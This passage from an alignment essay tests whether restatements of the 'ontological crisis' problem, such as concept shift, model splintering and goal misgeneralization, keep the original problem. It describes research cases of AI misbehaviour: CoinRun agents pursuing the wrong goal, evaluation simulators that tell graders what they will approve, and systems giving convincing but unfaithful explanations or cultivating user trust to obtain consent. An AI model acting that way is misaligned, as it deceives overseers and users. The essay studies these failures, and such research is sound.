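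An agent's goal can be of either kind. People could pick out diamonds long before they knew about carbon, so a goal about diamonds is fairly close to the magnetic needle example, while a goal about people's dignity is closer to the ritual. But finding the same samples again does not settle every case. A diamond made of carbon-14 would scratch glass like any other, and an agent that identified diamonds by scratching glass would accept it whether or not its builders wanted it to.

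McAllister's distinction also applies to the problem that researchers are trying to restate. Unlike the needle, an ontological crisis is detectable only after someone has described a goal and what would count as carrying it over. A researcher therefore can't just point to an event inside a network and declare it the same phenomenon. To show that it is, the researcher has to examine which cases the new description includes and what solving the restated problem would achieve.

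### Reductions in computer science

In computer science, a reduction is an exact way of using the solution to one problem to solve another. Suppose a host wants to invite the largest possible group of people in which no two are feuding. Ann is feuding with Bob, Carl and Dina, and there are no other feuds. The host has a program that solves a different problem. It takes a list of feuds and finds the smallest set of people whose removal would leave no feuds. She enters her list, the program returns "Ann", and she invites everyone else.

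The reduction has two steps. A forward map *f* turns each instance *x* of the old problem into an instance of the new one, and a backward map *g* turns solutions of the new problem into solutions of the old:

if y solves f(x), then g(y) solves x

Here *f* leaves the list as it is, and *g* replaces a set of people with everyone outside it. If the host forgot the second step, she would invite only Ann.

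Computer scientists usually require both maps to be easy to compute, because otherwise the maps could solve the problem themselves and the program in the middle would be irrelevant. A reduction in one direction, from the host's problem to the program's, shows that the program's problem is at least as hard, but not that the two are the same. One could, for example, use a machine that answers every question in mathematics to do simple addition.

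### Applying the tests

The following list is a new proposal made here. Kuhn, Field and McAllister were writing about scientific theories, and none of them proposed it.

- Coverage: every case of the old problem is a case of the new one.
- Separation: the new description lets someone tell the old cases apart from cases that were never the old problem.
- Solution transfer: a solution to the new problem also solves the old one.
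- Open choice: where evidence didn't determine how to carry the goal over, the new description leaves that visible and doesn't settle it by definition.

It helps to try the tests on a deliberately bad restatement, such as "an ontological crisis occurs when an agent learns something new and then behaves erratically."

The coverage test is to describe the known cases in the new terms and check whether each still counts as a crisis. The bad restatement fails this test because the corridor agent whose goal was the second cell has a crisis, even though its shuttling is orderly.

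Failing the coverage test is more informative than passing it. Few cases have been published, and most have obvious answers, so a new definition could fit them all and still miss a kind of crisis that nobody has written about. A definition can also pass by being very broad. For example, "the agent might do something its designers did not want" covers the corridor and the diamond maker, but also almost every other problem in AI safety.

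The separation test guards against this by requiring a restatement to give people some way to pick out the original cases, even if it also includes others. The near misses are useful for applying this test, and the five parts of the original problem explain why each one is a near miss. For example, a robot might discover a second route to the kitchen and dither because both routes are equally good. The bad restatement counts this robot because it has learned something and behaves erratically, although its goal of reaching the kitchen is as well defined as before. The restatement doesn't mention the goal, so people can't use it to distinguish this robot from an agent in crisis.

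People may disagree about the list of near misses, since it includes AIXI-atomic, one of Arbital's own examples. A restatement that includes AIXI-atomic can still pass if it marks the difference. A restatement can also be faithful if it draws a distinction that researchers can't yet check in a real network, for instance because they don't know the network's goal, though this limits how much they can do with it.

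To test for solution transfer, we imagine a perfect solution to the new problem and check what it leaves unsolved in an old case. A perfect solution to the bad restatement might be a rule that prevents abrupt changes in behaviour. Under that rule, the diamond maker that has just learned nuclear physics would keep doing what it was doing, but its utility function would still have no values for anything in its new model.

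Subtler failures are likely. Suppose the restated problem is to detect when an agent's ontology changes, and someone builds a detector that is never wrong. The detector would be valuable, because the programmers could stop the agent in time. But they would still have to solve the original problem of deciding what the agent's goal should now be.

This test can mislead if translating the new solution back to the old case already supplies the answer. If a method works once somebody has marked the diamonds in the new model, that person has done the rebinding, not the method. The test also needs at least one case like carbon-14, since easy cases such as ordinary carbon are not enough. A full solution to such a case either makes the choice or identifies it for someone with the authority to make it.

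To apply the open-choice test, one takes a case in which the candidate meanings disagree, such as the second cell or the storage ring, puts it in the new terms, and checks whether more than one answer is still possible. Another restatement, much better than the one about erratic behaviour, defines an ontological crisis as the task of finding the φ that minimises de Blanc's total mismatch between two models. This describes the corridor exactly, and its answer gives cell 3 about half credit. De Blanc offered φ as a method for solving the problem, and a method has to produce some answer. But if minimising the mismatch is the problem itself, a designer's objection that cell 3 should get no credit no longer counts as a disagreement about the solution. The restatement has removed the designer's question, just as the question of what causes gravity was removed.

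Vague wording can make a restatement look more open than it should. A description that leaves it unclear whether even ordinary carbon counts as carbon reopens a question that the old goal had settled. A good guide is Field's rule that the answer is fixed wherever all the reasonable candidates agree. Another mistake is to treat ignorance as an open choice, as an agent with a goal about heat might do before it learned the molecular theory. A choice is open in the relevant sense if someone who knew all the facts about both models would still have to make it.

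### Why measurability is not a fifth test

Restating the problem for networks is attractive largely because it makes the problem measurable. Researchers can train a network, edit its activations and count its errors, whereas AIXI-atomic exists only on paper. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described this kind of improvement in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called the replacement of a vague concept by a more precise one "explication" and set four conditions for it. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (meaning that it supports general statements), and as simple as the other conditions allow. One of his examples was the everyday word "fish", which people had once used for whales too. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, about which they could make many more true general statements.

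A good measurement adds exactness and often fruitfulness, but it doesn't ensure similarity. Kuhn's *Dubbing and Redubbing* describes how physicists after Newton replaced the pan balance with the spring balance for measuring force. To read a force from a stretched spring, they relied on Newton's third law and on Hooke's law, which relates the force to the stretch. The instrument depended on the new concept of force, so no number of careful readings could show whether an older concept had survived. A measurement of change in a network's features also depends on someone's definition of a feature.

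Measurability is therefore neither necessary for passing the four tests nor enough to pass any of them. It is still a good reason to prefer one faithful restatement to another, and it can be a good reason to study an unfaithful one, as long as nobody presents the results as progress on the original problem.

### Are the tests too strict?

Carnap's example of fish suggests an objection to the coverage test. Useful explications always change their concepts, and the zoologists' term "fish" would fail the test because it leaves out whales. Since that term was a successful replacement, perhaps something is wrong with the test.

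The tests allow the new description to use none of de Blanc's words or mathematics and to include cases he never considered. They restrict the inference from "we have solved the new problem" to "we have solved the old one". The zoologists' definition of fish serves zoology well, but a government that had promised to protect everything people called fish would have stopped protecting whales if it had then adopted that definition.

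Hao's *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* describes a similar dilemma about reference. Theories that tie a term to its old description can't explain how it keeps its referent when scientists change their theory, while theories that tie it to its causal origins are criticized for making reference too easy. A test of restatements can likewise be too strict, by requiring the old description word for word, or too lenient, by accepting any resemblance.

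The objection does show that a single pass-or-fail verdict is too crude. A restatement that handles everything except the missing sister keeps most of the problem, so it shouldn't be grouped with the one about erratic behaviour. It is more useful to report which tests a restatement passes and which cases it leaves out.

### Are some problems better lost?

A different objection is that scientists sometimes lose a problem because it was a bad one. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a component of flammable materials that escapes when they burn. On this theory, a heated metal loses its phlogiston and leaves a powder, the calx. Heating the calx with charcoal, which is rich in phlogiston, restores the metal. Antoine Lavoisier replaced this account with one based on oxygen, and Kuhn thought that chemistry lost some of its explanatory power as a result. Vihalemm (2000)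 disagrees in *The Kuhn-loss Thesis and the Case of Phlogiston Theory*, arguing that Kuhn confused phlogiston as a theoretical term with an older, pre-scientific "principle", and that no real scientific achievement was lost.

If he is right, the loss was harmless. But *Lost in Innovation*, a forum post on the same episode, argues that Lavoisier's followers tried to explain everything by composition and so missed most of what chemists now explain by energy, as well as the role of electrons, which move between substances in roughly the way phlogiston was supposed to. A century later, the chemist William Odling credited both sides with part of the truth. The people who dropped these questions could not easily have known which ones would matter again.

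The commenter on Arbital who called the ontology problem an artifact of the diamond example may still be right about parts of it. If so, somebody should be able to show that a particular question was confused, and the open-choice test allows that. It rules out only dropping a question because the new definitions can't express it. The carbon-14 question also differs in practice from the one about gravity. Physicists could ignore what caused the attraction without affecting the planets' orbits, but a diamond maker with a stock of carbon-14 will either turn it into diamonds or leave it alone, even if its designers no longer have a way to ask which they wanted.

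## Restating the crisis as a change in what features and labels mean

Machine learning has its own terms for the ways data can change after training, and two of them sound a good deal like an ontological crisis. Suppose a system receives inputs X and has to predict labels Y. The probability of seeing a given input with a given label splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y | X) is how likely each label is for a given input. In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. In concept shift, also called concept drift, P(Y | X) changes and P(X) stays the same. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses these definitions and suggests that concept drift may be harder to adapt to, because P(Y | X) is what the system was trying to learn.

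"Concept" here means only the relation between inputs and correct labels, so "statistical concept shift" is a safer name. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting articles into local and world news. Two newspapers in different cities may receive the same articles but will label different ones as local. A program trained on one newspaper's labels will therefore mislabel some articles at the other, although nobody's understanding of the news has changed.

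### A tray of stones

A jeweller might use a machine that tests whether stones scratch glass and labels those that do as diamonds. In training, half the stones scratch glass. Of those, 90 percent are diamonds and the rest are sapphires. Then either a new supplier sends fewer hard stones, or the jeweller decides that laboratory-grown diamonds should no longer get the label.

| Situation | Stones that scratch glass | Diamonds among those stones | Machine's error rate |
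|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50% | 90% | 5% |
| New supplier (covariate shift) | 20% | 90% | 2% |
| Jeweller's new rule (statistical concept shift) | 50% | 60% | 20% |

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) induces covariate drift by blurring images or changing their backgrounds while keeping the labels, and concept drift by swapping the labels while keeping the images.

Neither shift requires any change inside the machine. The jeweller's new rule, for example, changes P(Y | X) but does not alter a network that has finished training. An internal concept shift is a change in what a network's representation of a concept covers, or in how the network uses that representation. If a network sorted the stones from photographs and engineers went on training it with the same photographs and labels, its one feature for diamonds might split into two, one for colourless diamonds and one for yellow,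 while P(X) and P(Y | X) stayed the same.

Now suppose every diamond in training was made of carbon-12, and the engineers then add an isotope detector. The probability that a stone counts as a diamond, given that it scratches glass and consists of carbon-14, is the share of training stones with all three properties divided by the share with the last two. Both shares are zero, so the training data give no old value for a new one to differ from.

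*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined whenever the old and new data contain different inputs. Both it and *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) propose, roughly, matching old inputs to new ones so that the total difference between matched inputs is as small as possible, then comparing their labels. This would match the carbon-14 diamond with the ordinary stones most like it. But the comparison needs a label for the carbon-14 diamond, so somebody must already have decided whether it counts as a diamond.

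### The suggestion of 2016

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posted a short note on the forum LessWrong in January 2016, which is listed there as a stub. He suggested that an ontological crisis and bad behaviour outside the training environment might be the same problem. In both cases, an agent has learned to respond to regular features of its surroundings and then loses them, either because they turn out to be different from what it thought or because its new surroundings don't have them. It then extrapolates badly from partial training data.

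One reader replied that an ontological crisis and a new environment need different remedies. After a crisis, an agent that keeps a store of labelled examples can use them to redefine its terms, because the regular features are still there and the agent only has to compute them differently. In a new environment, the agent may need more data because no one could extrapolate far enough from what it has.

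The reply works well for ordinary carbon, which a diamond maker could recognise again from its stored samples. The diamond maker should keep the samples themselves, not only the rule it used to recognise them. *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* describes a rule for telling dogs from rocks that, when extended, counts black rocks as dogs and white poodles as something else. Someone who still had the original dogs would be less likely to make that mistake.

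Samples of ordinary carbon still don't determine the right label for carbon-14. A comment on *implications of automated ontology identification* makes the general point that two settings can share the same easy labelled cases but have different right answers for a new case. So the hardest crises also need more data, in the form of new labels, and whoever supplies a label makes a choice about the goal.

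Another reader proposed letting the agent build any model but assign value only in its original terms. It could switch to new terms once valuations in the old and new terms matched. But at low speeds, rest mass and relativistic mass are both practically equal to Newton's "mass", so an agent could switch to either one and only later find that they differ.

### When features come apart

In 2020 Armstrong gave the idea a formal version and called it model splintering. He writes a model as

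M = {F, E, Q}

F is a set of features, such as pressure and temperature. E is the set of environments in which the model works, and Q is a probability distribution that predicts some features from others. A refined model has its own F\*, E\* and Q\*, and a map *q* takes new environments to the corresponding old ones.

For example, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres for one mole of any gas in a one-litre container at 300 kelvin. The van der Waals equation accounts for differences between molecules, and gives about 22.1 atmospheres for carbon dioxide and 25.2 for helium. Switching to the second model therefore splits one environment into several. A goal about pressure still makes sense, because pressure is a feature of both models.

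A reward function R, which plays the part of a utility function, carries over if

R\*(e\*) = R(q(e\*))

for every new environment e\* that *q* covers. This is de Blanc's U∘φ in different symbols, except that φ covers every state of the new model and *q* may cover only some. Where *q* doesn't reach, the equation leaves R\* free.

Armstrong's main example is a factory that handles smooth red cubes and furry blue eggs. The old model contains only colour and texture, and the goal is to count red objects. The new model adds shape and whether an object glows in the dark, which the eggs do and the cubes don't. At first, counting red things, smooth things or cubes gives the same total, as does any weighted average of these counts. Then a furry red cube arrives. It scores 1 by colour, 0 by texture, and 0.75 if all four features have equal weight. The reward function has now splintered, meaning that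 two or more simple ways of carrying it over to the new model disagree substantially. Adding features does not splinter the reward function if no object with such a mix of features ever appears.

De Blanc's corridor fits this description closely. The features "one step from the left end" and "two steps from the right end" describe the same cell in a corridor of four cells, but different cells once a fifth is added.

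The word "simple" is meant to exclude rules such as "count red objects, except this one". A reader pointed out that such exceptions can be right, since the factory might keep one cube in a display case that the sorting robot should leave alone. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked what would rule out values that reverse once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. Armstrong appealed to simplicity, to what people want their own values to be like, and to the lack of evidence for such a reversal. These grounds are sensible, but they mean the definition of splintering already relies on some judgment about which candidates are reasonable.

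### What the agent should do then

Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for extending a concept once its features no longer occur together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, takes death as its example. When doctors defined death as the heart stopping, the other signs of death reliably followed. A police AI trained on that definition would now arrest heart-transplant surgeons. The primer recommends extending the concept while preserving as much of its meaning as possible, which for death has mostly meant defining it as brain death.

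The agent must first generate several candidates. It can then use unlabelled data to learn which ones matter. Armstrong's example in the interview is a set of images with two zeros or two ones, one digit above the other. Any curve of either digit would be enough to tell the images apart. If the agent then sees many unlabelled images of a zero above a one, it can tell that "top digit" and "bottom digit" are the features to separate. But it still doesn't know whether its labels referred to the top digit or the bottom one.

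It can ask a person, which Armstrong called a stopgap for current systems, or it can combine the candidates cautiously, for instance by adding their logarithms. For the conservationist, the candidates might be the total number of giraffes and the population of the rarest species. Her plan to add southern giraffes and lose the northern ones would reduce the rarest species to zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the plan would get the lowest possible combined score however many giraffes there were in total.

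The same formula gives a less comfortable result for diamonds. Let A be the number of ordinary diamonds and B the number made of carbon-14. If one candidate counts both kinds and the other counts only the ordinary ones, the agent maximises

log(A + B) + log A

When B is zero, another ordinary diamond adds about 2/A to the score and a carbon-14 diamond adds about 1/A. Carbon-14 therefore gets half credit, much as cell 3 did in the corridor, although nobody has decided that it should. Armstrong told AXRP that the cautious mixture was a placeholder and that it fails when candidates are direct opposites. He thought getting the right candidate onto the list was a bigger problem than choosing from it.

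He also put all such cases on a continuum, from a car painted a new colour to a complete change of ontology. Franklin and colleagues accordingly describe splintering as a variation on out-of-distribution behaviour, and use the term both for changes in the environment and for an AI's move to a new model. A reader of the 2020 proposal had objected to this. A classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs will probably misclassify a white cat, but its features have not changed. Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered if the same insights might help with both cases. The reader answered that preventing them takes different measures, because engineers watch the environment in one case and restrict how the system may change its own model in the other. That seems right, and it is a reason to keep the terms separate.

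### Is a change of meaning a distribution shift?

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) rejects the comparison with distribution shift. The paper argues that a fixed encoding of human values will stop fitting the world as AI systems change it. It treats distribution shift as a statistical problem that engineers can in principle detect and correct by retraining. But it argues that retraining doesn't fix a conceptual change, such as a change in what "helpfulness" means, because people express the new preference data in the old vocabulary.

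One of the paper's examples is transparency. Engineers train a system to explain its reasoning clearly, and it later becomes able to write clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparency" could then mean either clear explanation or faithful explanation. The other example is consent. Users approve an assistant's actions because they trust it, and it has cultivated that trust because trusting users are easier to assist.

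This is too strong as a general claim about distributions. If people stop labelling a certain explanation "transparent" while its text stays the same, P(Y | X) has changed, which is statistical concept shift by the textbook definition. Retraining on the new labels would help if the labellers had adopted the new distinction and could see it in the inputs.

Often the old features don't capture the new distinction. Suppose half of all clear explanations are unfaithful, but the text is no different when they are. A classifier that reads only the text can then do no better than chance at telling which clear explanations are faithful, however many new labels it gets. Doing better requires a new variable, Z, for what happened inside the system. This replaces P(Y | X) with P(Y | X, Z), which is a different quantity rather than a new value of the old one. If every clear explanation in training was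 faithful, the old data also leave P(Y | X, Z) undefined (0/0) for clear but unfaithful explanations, as with the carbon-14 diamond. In these cases Spizzirri is right that "distribution shift" is a poor description.

Consent is a weaker example. The paper treats consent manipulated through synthetic relationships as a new ethical category, but courts have long set aside agreements obtained by abusing someone's trust. People already drew most of this distinction, and the training labels didn't cover cases that depended on it.

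Unlike de Blanc, Spizzirri is mainly concerned with what the paper calls conceptual closure, in which training fixes the categories that a system uses to interpret values. Such a system never replaces its ontology, so it is in much the same position as AIXI-atomic. Spizzirri proposes a system that revises its own value concepts through continuing interaction with people, but leaves open whether anyone can build one and concedes that its values might drift from human ones. Each revision in such a system could cause the crisis that de Blanc described.

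### Which parts survive

Statistical concept shift fails all four tests. On coverage, it misses the diamond maker that starts storing diamonds as a repeating pattern, because neither the stones nor their labels have changed. On separation, it includes the newspaper in another city, which it can't distinguish from a crisis because it has no term for the system's model. Solutions don't transfer, because even a perfect method for learning new labels would need somebody to label the carbon-14 diamond. It also fails on open choice. If half the labellers accept carbon-14 and half don't, P(Y | X) is 0.5, and a dispute about the goal looks like noise. The definition keeps none of the five parts, although a value judgment can appear in the labels once somebody has made it.

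Model splintering keeps much more of the crisis. It includes a goal defined over the old features, a better model that replaces the old one, and several ways of carrying the goal over that fit the old evidence equally well. It doesn't cover the missing sister, because *q* has to reach every old environment. Armstrong was aware of such cases. He told AXRP that his formalism also allows looser matches between models, and that the ancient Greek concepts of air and fire have no real successors. But a definition based on disagreement between candidate ways of carrying the goal over is of little use when there are no candidates.

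The restatement passes the separation test if people record whether F changed or the agent only met new environments, which Armstrong's continuum makes easy to forget. Solutions transfer in part. A perfect list of candidates would include carbon-14 as a case for the designers to decide, but somebody has to supply *q* first, and for a diamond, supplying *q* is a large share of the rebinding.

Whether the designers have a choice depends on how much *q* covers. If *q* ignores neutrons, it maps carbon-14 to the old "carbon". Carbon-14 diamonds must then count under the equation for R\*, so the designers cannot decide otherwise. If *q* covers only the kinds of stone that the old model was tested on, the designers can still decide whether carbon-14 diamonds count, at least until the agent adds up the logarithms.

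For a trained network, the ontology also depends on how F is defined. It never changes if F is the set of pixels the network receives, but it can change whenever training continues if F is the set of features the network has learned. In the second case, researchers have to find those features inside the network before they can tell whether any have split.

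## Restating the crisis as goal misgeneralization

Researchers define goal misgeneralization by what an agent does, so they can study it without finding features inside a network. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. De Blanc's agent might end up in much the same state after a bad choice of φ. With trained agents, researchers can easily run the experiment by putting the agent in a new situation and observing which goal it pursues.

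### A coin at the end of the level

The early experiments use reinforcement learning. A network controls an agent in a game, the game gives a numerical reward for certain outcomes, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make rewarded behaviour more likely. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to test whether such agents can play levels they have not seen in training. The character starts at the far left, has to get past obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching the coin at the far right.

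In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels of this kind and then moved the coin. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct, since it came only from the coin, but in training, reaching the coin had always meant reaching the end. The researchers found similar failures in three other tasks.

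| Task | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right end |
| Maze I | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze II | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem |
| Keys and Chests | Two chests for every key, reward for opening chests | Two keys for every chest | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

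Evan Hubinger had the idea for the first maze in 2019, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). In the last task, the agent sometimes detected the keys it already owned, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those too.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test. The maze agent responded less to varied training, and kept using location as a guide even when the cheese could be anywhere in a sizeable region around the corner.

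They also tried to find out which goal the CoinRun agent had learned. Their training method produces an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of a level, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Then they built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. The actor's behaviour fits the goal "move right" and the critic's estimates fit "be at the wall", so no single goal explains both, even in this small system.

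An agent can also fail because it has simply stopped working, and the formal definition excludes that case. It compares two explanations of the agent's path τ through the environment. One explanation treats the system as pursuing some reward function, and the other treats it as a "device" that follows a fixed rule and pursues nothing. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the reward in the test is low and, on average,

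p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

In a small grid, a path to the place where the goal used to be had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second (lower means more probable). For the path of an agent that had only memorised a route and got lost, the figures were 72 and 69.

### Failures without a reward

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give a definition meant to apply outside reinforcement learning as well. A system meets it if, in the test setting, the system has the capabilities that the intended goal requires but its behaviour fits some other goal. They count a capability as present if a small amount of tuning would bring it out, and they call this part of the definition provisional. They do not require the system to represent a goal internally.

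One example of goal misgeneralization is an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When a new partner visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent received its rewards as input, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. Another example is Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. Its prompt contained ten worked arithmetic problems, each with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer first asked the user for the missing values. When given 6 + 2, Gopher asked what 6 was.

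Their hypothetical examples are closer to de Blanc's concerns. In one, an AI scheduler learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's meetings with her friends, which always take place in restaurants. When the pandemic begins, it keeps booking restaurants even though it knows she would prefer a video call. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world always stay fixed during training, for example, that quantum computers have not replaced ordinary ones. The composition of matter could be another. But the scheduler understands the pandemic and errs only in the goal it pursues.

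They deliberately designed many of their examples to misgeneralize, as they acknowledge, so the examples are no guide to how common the problem is.

### What fills the gap when training leaves a goal open

If two goals fit the training equally well, something other than the reward must determine which one the agent learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which goal that would be. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and gave most of them a second stage of training with another object. They then tested 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object each agent reached first. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that none of these agents had seen in training.

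The training did not require consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, but the agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the data to give every object a score for each agent. For about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas the agent in Langosco's second maze had preferred the yellow gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. The preference therefore seems to depend on details unrelated to what anyone intended, such as the network and the objects' appearance.

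They then modelled how the preferences form. In their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training on an object raises these until the object's total reaches a fixed level. Some features are more salient, meaning that they gain value faster. In the simplest version, where training on one feature doesn't affect the others, each feature's share of the total is proportional to the square of its salience. Suppose that a cross is twice as salient as the colour red. After training on red crosses, a black cross is worth

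2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8

of a red cross, and a red ring is worth the remaining 0.2.

This amounts to a rule for extending a goal to new cases, and it depends about as little on what the designers wanted as de Blanc's φ does. If a network learned to value diamonds through two features, being carbon and having a certain weight, it would assign a carbon-14 diamond only a fraction of an ordinary diamond's value. The fraction would depend on which feature was easier to learn.

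Goals from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even when the second reward was unrelated to them. If larger systems behave the same way, designers who decide against carbon-14 may not be able to retrain a system to stop valuing it. The evidence so far comes from one kind of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each sequence of goals. A version of the predictive model that ignored the order of training also predicted the network's choices nearly as well as the full version.

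### Honest answers and approved answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the most exact definition of goal misgeneralization. The paper is about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a problem Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021. The problem is how to train a capable system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things that are latent, meaning that the developers can't observe them even if the system observes them directly.

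The paper's running example is a weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers can't directly check an answer about it. The paper distinguishes two things they might hope for. A truthful answer is one that is correct. An honest answer is the one that the system itself considers most probable: *y* is an honest answer to a question about Y if, for every other value ŷ,

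Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations)

The subscript A means that the probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world, Mᴬ, rather than from the true model, M\*. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report makes an honest decision that isn't truthful.

The person or program that grades answers in training can only go by its best guess. A system may therefore learn to give whatever answer this evaluator would mark correct, like the agent that predicted the engineer's labels for computer code. The paper calls such a system an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator infers sunshine from warm, dry weather, the simulator and an honest reporter will disagree on a cold, bright day.

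The paper's Definition 9 states what has gone wrong in cases like this. An agent with a training objective U goal misgeneralises on new distributions if it meets two conditions:

1. On the training distributions, it acts optimally according to U.
2. On the new distributions, it acts optimally according to some other objective Ũ, and very badly according to U.

Lemma 1 gives conditions under which training can produce such an agent. Suppose that U and Ũ have the same optimal policies on every training distribution, but that on some other distribution every policy that is optimal for Ũ performs very badly under U. Suppose also that the training method might produce any agent that is optimal for U in training. To prove the lemma, take an agent that is optimal for Ũ on every distribution. It is optimal for U in training, so the method might produce it, and on the other distribution it performs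 very badly under U.

Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to ELK. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make one elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between capable agents may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Theorem 5.1 covers the case where the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Under its assumptions, every fully capable agent is then an evaluation simulator.

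Theorem 5.2 rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone. It depends heavily on the assumption that the training method is indifferent, but Brown and Young's agents show that real training methods favour some features over others. The theorem still allows for a method that happens to favour honesty, or one that examines the network's internals as well as its answers.

Whether an agent misgeneralises under Definition 9 also depends on which objective we take as U. The theorem's proof takes U to be the objective of giving true answers. But the reward in training comes from the evaluator, and if we take that reward as U, the evaluation simulator is optimal everywhere and the honest agent is the one that misgeneralises. The definition is therefore useful only once someone has specified the intended objective.

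### The variables that everyone shares

The paper assumes that the true model and the agent's model contain the same variables, and that a question refers unambiguously to one of these variables. It acknowledges that the first assumption sets aside what Christiano and his co-authors called ontology mismatch, where a human and an AI system divide the world into different things.

Without these assumptions, an honest reporter would be a large step towards solving the diamond maker problem. Designers could ask how many diamonds each plan would produce and have the agent follow the plan with the highest number. But the assumptions make the word "diamond" refer to something in the agent's model before training begins, so the hardest part of the rebinding is already done.

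Definition 9 is, in a sense, already written without the shared variables, since it refers to the world, the distributions, the objectives and the agent's policies, but not to Mᴬ. The proof of Lemma 1 doesn't need the assumption of shared variables either. The definition of honesty does, because if the agent's model has no variable Y, the probabilities that define an honest answer don't exist. The paper raises the missing sister's problem in its list of limitations, where it asks what honesty would even mean for "a variable which does not map to anything in your world model".

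Definition 9 does not need the assumption because it does not refer to the agent's ontology. The goal is specified entirely by U, which can depend only on variables that the developers observe. Developers who have never heard of neutrons will write a U that gives a carbon-14 diamond the same value as any other. If carbon-14 were plentiful and an agent declined to use it, the agent would count as misgeneralising, even though its designers might have approved of its choice.

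We could try to restore the ontology to the definition by defining U over the agent's old model and asking whether the agent does badly by U after it adopts a new one. To answer, we need a version of U for the new model, which we lack in an ontological crisis. Field's treatment of "mass" suggests a weaker definition that avoids choosing one version. The agent has clearly misgeneralised if it does badly by every reasonable version of U, and the matter is open if it does badly by only some. The paper leaves models with different variables to future work.

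### Known cases in the new terms

The coverage test can start with the corridor, which had five cells all along. When the agent discovers the fifth, its model changes, but the world and the distribution of situations stay the same. Definition 9 requires new distributions, and there are none here. The definition in Langosco and colleagues also requires some aspect of the environment to change between training and test, and none does.

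One of Shah and colleagues' examples comes closer, because its agent never stops learning. The agent earns rewards by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. At first it was so bad at chopping that any improvement earned it more reward. It then became good enough to cut down nearly every tree, and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. There was no separate test, but the agent still faced a new situation, because it had left few trees where there had been many. A diamond maker that finds a more compact way to represent diamonds, by contrast, may face exactly the same situations as before.

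Two more kinds of crisis fall outside the definitions. If nothing in the new model has a utility, the agent may stop or act at random, and goal misgeneralization excludes agents that have lost their competence. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that got stuck after they turned its view upside down. The case of the missing sister is excluded for a different reason. If the goal is to find her and she doesn't exist, every plan scores zero by U, so searching forever is no worse than giving up.

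CoinRun is the obvious case for the separation test. The coin moved between training and test, but the network did not change, so any representation it had of the coin stayed the same. Its failure counts as goal misgeneralization, and so would the behaviour of an agent that adopted a better theory of matter and then competently made the wrong kind of diamond. The definitions don't distinguish the two cases, because none of them mentions a change in the agent's model. Someone could add that condition, but then that condition would identify the crises, and the rest of the definition would describe only one way they can end.

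### Would the CoinRun remedy help the diamond maker?

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied concept extrapolation to the moved coin in *CoinRun*. Their agent first trained in the usual way, with the coin at the right end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and no rewards, and saved what it saw in the first 50 time steps. An algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two hypotheses about what the reward was for, one corresponding to reaching the right end and the other to getting the coin.

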